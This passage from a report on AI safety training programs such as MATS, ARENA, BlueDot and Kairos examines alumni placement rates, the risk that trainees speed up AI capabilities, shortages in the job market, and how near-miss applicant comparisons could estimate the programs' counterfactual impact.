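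In MATS's 2024 survey, one of 72 alumni (1.4%) reported doing capabilities work, meaning work to make AI more powerful. Two more gave that answer too late for MATS to include them, which would have raised the share to 4.1%. In the job descriptions they gave, which MATS published, two of the three said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities, though one of them also listed alignment. The third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which sounds like safety work.

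A more recent figure from MATS's career records is much higher, with one person in a capabilities job for every eight in safety, or 11% of those in either type of job. Part of the difference may come from who answered the survey, since someone who had left safety for capabilities might not want to tell MATS.

These numbers matter because some people worry that training programs help the companies build dangerous AI sooner. A reader of Kairos's funding announcement gave a hypothetical example in which AI progress at its current speed needs nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and high salaries attract plenty of people to capabilities work. The shortage of safety researchers would then limit AI progress, so a program that trained equal numbers of both could speed it up. On this view, even alumni who join safety teams may do harm if their work lets a company release stronger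 models sooner.

Kidd accepts part of this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, he said that all safety work is also capabilities work. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. He doubts that anyone could do serious safety research without such side effects, unless they worked in complete secrecy with enormous resources.

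The usual reply to the concern that some alumni go into capabilities work is that safety is much more neglected, so each extra person makes more difference there. Kidd made this argument in 2023 in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, and a supporter later illustrated it with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10 to 1 to 7 to 1. Even a program that sent half its alumni into capabilities would therefore improve the balance, and by MATS's own figures, far fewer than half of its alumni go there.

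That is a good answer to the worry about alumni who take capabilities jobs, but not to the worry that safety researchers speed up AI development, because a better ratio could still come with less time to prepare. The size of this effect depends on the job. A researcher who tests models for a government institute probably speeds up AI companies less than one who makes a company's products more reliable. MATS doesn't publish enough detail to show how many alumni do each kind of work. It reports that more than 200 work at a group of organisations that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the think tank RAND, but it doesn't give a number for each.

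People who want to avoid the frontier companies can still do technical research. Kidd thinks a lot of excellent interpretability work uses models anyone can download, because today's second-tier models are about as capable as the best ones were about a year ago. He thinks some other research, such as work on whether weak models can supervise strong ones, benefits more from access to the newest systems.

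*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) concedes that bringing people into the field can do harm, for instance by empowering people who make things worse. Bergal's best guess is that the benefits have been substantially larger, but describes this as an intuition and leaves most of the counterarguments aside. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, BlueDot and Kairos, so this is the view of someone already committed to the programs.

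### Graduates and jobs

The placement rates mostly cover people who entered the field when it was smaller and fewer people were competing for jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so that year's fellows would equal at least half the field and could outnumber it.

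If 80% of them found work in AI safety, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people, and the field would have to grow by 40% to 100% in a year to employ them. The real number of new jobs needed is lower, because some fellows already work in the field, some return to university and some do a second fellowship. A few employers are also growing that fast. Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, was doubling. But these are among the fastest-growing teams, so someone finishing a fellowship now would be unwise to expect the 80% that MATS reports for its earlier alumni.

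Interest is growing even faster than the programs. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, though Kairos thinks many of the additional applications were weaker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At that rate, good applicants will miss out partly by luck, especially when reviewers have thousands of applications to read.

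Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and a clear need for people, but say that applicants "are not at our bar". Part of the reason is a shortage of supervisors. On some teams at the leading companies, one manager already has 10 to 20 people, so these teams look for recruits who can soon lead others. The field can therefore have unfilled jobs and unemployed graduates at once. Kidd says that there will always be jobs for the best people, while many who retrain don't get hired.

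The other big shortage is of generalists, who run programs, manage projects, organise events and keep an organisation working. In April, Kairos argued that this had become the field's largest talent gap. It counted about seven fellowships that train people for such work, with around 300 places in 2026. It also reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may get hundreds of applications but at most five from people who meet the core requirements. Kairos was launching a residency for generalists at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reached a similar one from a wider set of sources.

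The difficulty of hiring varies by role. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field. They want program managers and people who recruit or train researchers to know AI safety well already, and they want people in the most senior posts to have long management experience too. Candidates tend to be committed but junior, or experienced but not especially concerned about AI risk. Research fellowships do little to fix this because they select for research skill, so a good organiser with no research background may not get in.

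There are narrower gaps as well. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills, but very few programs teach them. The field also has only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide. In policy, the obstacles are often practical, since a government job may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels.

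Someone with experience in one of these areas may therefore have better prospects than another junior researcher with a good MATS project. Kidd suggests that strong researchers who can't get hired start an organisation, which also creates jobs for others, and he says funders have plenty of money for this. He thinks the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. He admits this can be "deeply unsatisfying" for people who, like him, think AGI is near.

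## How much of the outcome the programs cause

A program's placement rate includes people who would have gone into AI safety anyway. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. This is much harder to measure, mainly because the programs choose their participants carefully.

### Selection

MATS had 120 fellows in summer 2026, from 2,210 completed applications. The application count comes from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data from May 2026. For its eighth round, ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 in another, and 27 people started. Kairos gives the figures for SPAR.

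| Program and round | Applications | Places | Places as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 | 5% |
| ARENA 8.0, May 2026 | 571 | 27 | 5% |
| SPAR, latest round | 6,000 | Over 500 | Over 8% |

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so selection probably explains more of the success of recent fellows than of early ones.

Programs select for the same qualities that help people get safety jobs. ARENA's two main criteria are technical skill and how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development. If a program admitted 100 people, 80 of whom would have found safety jobs within a year anyway, it could report an 80% placement rate without teaching them anything. ARENA's six confirmed jobs, for example, were all offered before the course, so its teaching did not lead to those offers.

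### The audit of 17 programs

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 training programs in 2026, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot. None had published any comparison group. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures, and one gave its full cost per outcome. The programs that discussed counterfactual impact relied on participants' own guesses.

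ML4Good, which wasn't one of the 17 programs audited, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes a response rate and a cost per outcome. ML4Good also said it would aim to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have entered it anyway and the job wouldn't have gone to someone equally good. For example, if a fellow gets a research job at a safety nonprofit that she would have got without the fellowship, the program made no difference to her career. If she needed the fellowship to get the job but the runner-up was just as good, the program changed who has the job without improving the nonprofit's research.

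None of the 17 programs had published anything about who else would have taken the jobs. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a note on headhunting by 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

How much a program changes the outcome probably depends on the job. MATS's interviews suggest that a shortage of supervisors keeps promising candidates out of junior research jobs, so a fellow who gets such a job has probably displaced someone nearly as good. An extra candidate matters more for generalist jobs, which have few suitable applicants, and alumni who start organisations may add the most.

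### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact accepted 342 of 450 applicants (76%) to its 2022 AI alignment course, so selection explains much less of the participants' outcomes than at MATS or ARENA. BlueDot estimated from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. It later looked everyone up online and surveyed them in January 2024, and found that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

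BlueDot credits the course with far fewer than 105 new safety workers, because it compared each person's later work with the career plans in their application.

| Situation when they applied | People later working on AI safety | BlueDot's view of the course's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | None claimed |
| Wanted to, with tentative plans | 85 | Found useful roles sooner and did better in them |
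| No stated interest in a safety career | 20 | Would mostly not be in the field otherwise |

The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 additional workers, but £7,500 for each of the 20 whom BlueDot counts as new entrants. The estimate of 20 is a bit generous, because BlueDot says in one place that only "most" of them needed the course. If 15 needed it, the cost rises to £10,000 each.

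Even the 20 could have entered the field for other reasons. They applied for a course on alignment, so they already had some interest in the subject. ChatGPT was also released in the two years after they applied, which probably drew people into AI safety regardless of the course. Some may have gone on to other programs that also claim credit for them.

The count may also leave out some people who entered the field because of the course, since many people with tentative plans never carry them out. If a tenth of the 85 would have given up without the course, that would add eight or nine new entrants.

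Twenty therefore seems a fair guess, though the true number could easily be half or double that. Even at £15,000 per new entrant, the course would look cheap compared with MATS, which offered each summer 2026 fellow $27,000 in stipend and computing alone. But BlueDot's figure excludes the participants' time and any later training they needed.

Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they're already interested in its topic, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. They can't know this for any one person, but they could still estimate the average effect with a good comparison group.

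### What alumni think would have happened

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program. This is presumably a share of those who had published, since only 68% of respondents had. Another 10% said MATS sped up their publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

The 78% is hard to interpret because it combines two different answers. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-five chance they wouldn't have written their paper could reasonably choose "possibly". The question was also about publications, and people can have a career in AI safety without any particular paper.

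Other answers suggest that many fellows were already heading into the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks such motivated people are the most likely to have found another way in. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done instead, 37% said alignment research, 24% without a mentor and 13% with one. Another 21% said they would have worked in a technology job unrelated to alignment.

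In MATS's 2025 survey, 32 alumni said the program had helped them through better research or technical skills, 30 through a stronger résumé, 24 through professional connections and 21 through a reference from their mentor. Better skills make a person more useful to an employer, while a stronger résumé may only help them get a job that someone equally good would otherwise have taken. The résumé could still help the employer if it shows that the person is the better candidate.

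Kairos believes that a large fraction of its roughly 80 placements are mostly due to its own programs, which is a stronger claim than the MATS survey results. It believes this because it reaches people early, many of them had not taken part in any other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after. People who only took part in Kairos's programs can't owe their placements to another program, but they might still have entered the field on their own.

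### Comparing near-miss applicants

Applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff provide a better test of a program's effect than asking alumni to guess what they would have done without it. These applicants wanted to do the program and almost got in, so what they did next shows roughly what the people just above the cutoff would have done if they had been rejected. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small.

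A basic study would have four steps:

1. Choose an outcome and a date before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Use the original application scores to find the people just above and just below the cutoff.
3. Look up what everyone in both groups is doing. Most of this is public. Ideally, whoever judges the outcomes shouldn't know who got in.
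4. Compare the share of each group working in AI safety.

This comparison slightly favours the program, because the people who got in had somewhat better scores. Regression discontinuity corrects for that. It fits one line relating outcomes to scores among rejected applicants, and another among admitted applicants. Both lines will probably slope upwards, because applicants with higher scores should do better. If nothing else changes suddenly at the cutoff, the gap between the lines at that point is the effect of getting in.

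Suppose the share of rejected applicants who later work in AI safety rises steadily from 30% at the lowest scores to 50% just below the admission cutoff. Among admitted applicants, it rises steadily from 65% just above the cutoff to 85% at the top. If applicants are spread evenly across the scores, the averages are 40% and 75%, so the program appears to add 35 percentage points. The jump at the cutoff is only 15 points, and the other 20 come from selection.

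#### How well applications predict performance

A near-miss comparison works best when small differences in score are weak evidence of ability. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), from the same unsigned analysis, tested how well information in fellows' applications predicted the ratings mentors gave them during the program. It reports R², the share of variation in the ratings that the application information accounts for.

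| MATS cohort | Fellows in the analysis | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 67 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 55 | 0.26 |

Applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation, although the accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25%. The analysis concludes that finely ranking the top applicants is largely guesswork. According to the MATS (2026) overview, applicants who did well on a coding test were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher than other participants.

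Selection could still be useful despite these results. Only people who got in have mentor ratings, and they differ much less from one another than the full pool of 2,200 applicants does. An application may help identify who is likely to enter the field but be poor at separating the 120th-best applicant from the 121st. R² is also less reliable in samples this small, since a model with several inputs can fit chance patterns in 57 people.

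Thomas-Walters cites similar evidence from a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior safety researchers and later re-rated them. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest was first rated "below average".

#### Where the cutoff is

Regression discontinuity also needs a score that determines who gets in, and MATS's summer 2026 round didn't have one for final offers. MATS scored applications and sent roughly the top 600 to the last stage, where mentors ranked the people they wanted. The cutoff at 600 wouldn't help much, because applicants just above and just below it both had almost no chance of joining MATS. Mentors hardly ever ranked people who had only just passed it.

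The more useful cutoff is on each mentor's list, between the last person who got an offer and the first who didn't. The about 63 people MATS put on its waiting list that summer seem like a good comparison group, apart from any who later got a place.

Some narrowly rejected applicants will get in on a later attempt. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Other narrowly rejected applicants will join a different program. A near-miss study would therefore measure the benefit of getting into this program now, compared with whatever people do after a rejection, including other training. That would help someone decide whether to fund one more place at MATS, but it would understate what all the programs achieve together.

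#### How many people a study needs

Small programs can't detect small effects. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, a study needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, 5% significance and 80% power. These give the study a 5% chance of finding an effect if the program has none, and an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one assumed.

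| Working in AI safety, admitted group | Working in AI safety, near-misses | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | About 80 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |

ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, so it would need three rounds to detect a 20-point difference and about ten to detect a 10-point one. With 30 people in each group, results of 80% and 60% would be consistent with any effect from a small loss to a gain of more than 40 points. Such a result would not be evidence that the program doesn't work.

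MATS is larger, and comparing all 120 fellows with the 63 people on the waiting list could just about detect a 20-point difference. But that comparison would include the strongest fellows, who aren't near the cutoff. Regression discontinuity needs more people than a simple comparison because it also has to estimate how outcomes change with applicants' scores on each side of the cutoff.

Thomas-Walters therefore suggests combining data from several programs, which would give a more precise average but less information about each one. The programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use old application data this way. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, which shares information about participants and job applicants with their consent. Kairos says the database could also track the impact of programs.

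In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of nine fellowships, Chris Clay looked for collaborators to analyse the programs' counterfactual impact. Thomas-Walters found no sign that anyone had done this analysis.

### How the programs reply

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and that some of its placements can be people who would have got there anyway. Speed is a benefit, especially if AI timelines are short. If BlueDot's course helped those 85 people start three months earlier on average, it added about 21 years of work. But BlueDot didn't publish how much time the course saved them. A near-miss study could measure this by comparing how long narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants took to get a first safety job.

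Kidd also argued that the best fellows would take a full-time job instead if they could get one, since MATS pays less and has less prestige. That is some evidence that fellows had no better offer when they joined, but it doesn't show that they would still have lacked one six months later.

Another reply is that a few exceptional alumni matter most. Someone who has worked with ML4Good said that it runs its camps mainly for the best three participants out of about 15, and that those three often have more impact than the other 12 combined. ML4Good would learn almost nothing about those three from a near-miss study. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wouldn't exist without MATS. If that is right, MATS's role in Apollo's creation could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

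Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make the largest difference to people near the cutoff. Neither side has data on this. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but it can't determine whether the program should exist. Investigating the most successful alumni individually, including by interviewing them, their cofounders and their employers, would help answer that second question.

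Programs may also help employers by screening candidates, even when they don't change who enters the field. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent to find the same person. The benefit could be large, given how much employers value having seen someone work. But if screening is the main benefit, a work trial of a few weeks might provide much of it for less money.

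Some evaluations exist but aren't public. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. These evaluations may well be better than anything the programs have published, but applicants and other donors can't check them. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better, and said the difficulty was finding evaluators who understand AI safety strategy. He said he would fund such a group himself if it weren't a conflict of interest.

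Randomising admissions met the strongest resistance. One critic suggested that MATS choose by lottery among its best applicants for one round and follow everyone afterwards. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that good mentors are scarcer than good fellows. Kidd argued that giving mentors weaker fellows would waste their time and might drive them away, and that the most important results would take 6 to 18 months to appear.

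That is a reasonable objection to randomising a whole round, but a near-miss study of past applicants wouldn't change who gets in or take up mentors' time. MATS could also limit a lottery to cases where a mentor has one place left and can't choose between two candidates. Collecting enough of these cases would take many rounds, but the mentor would lose very little by leaving the choice to chance.
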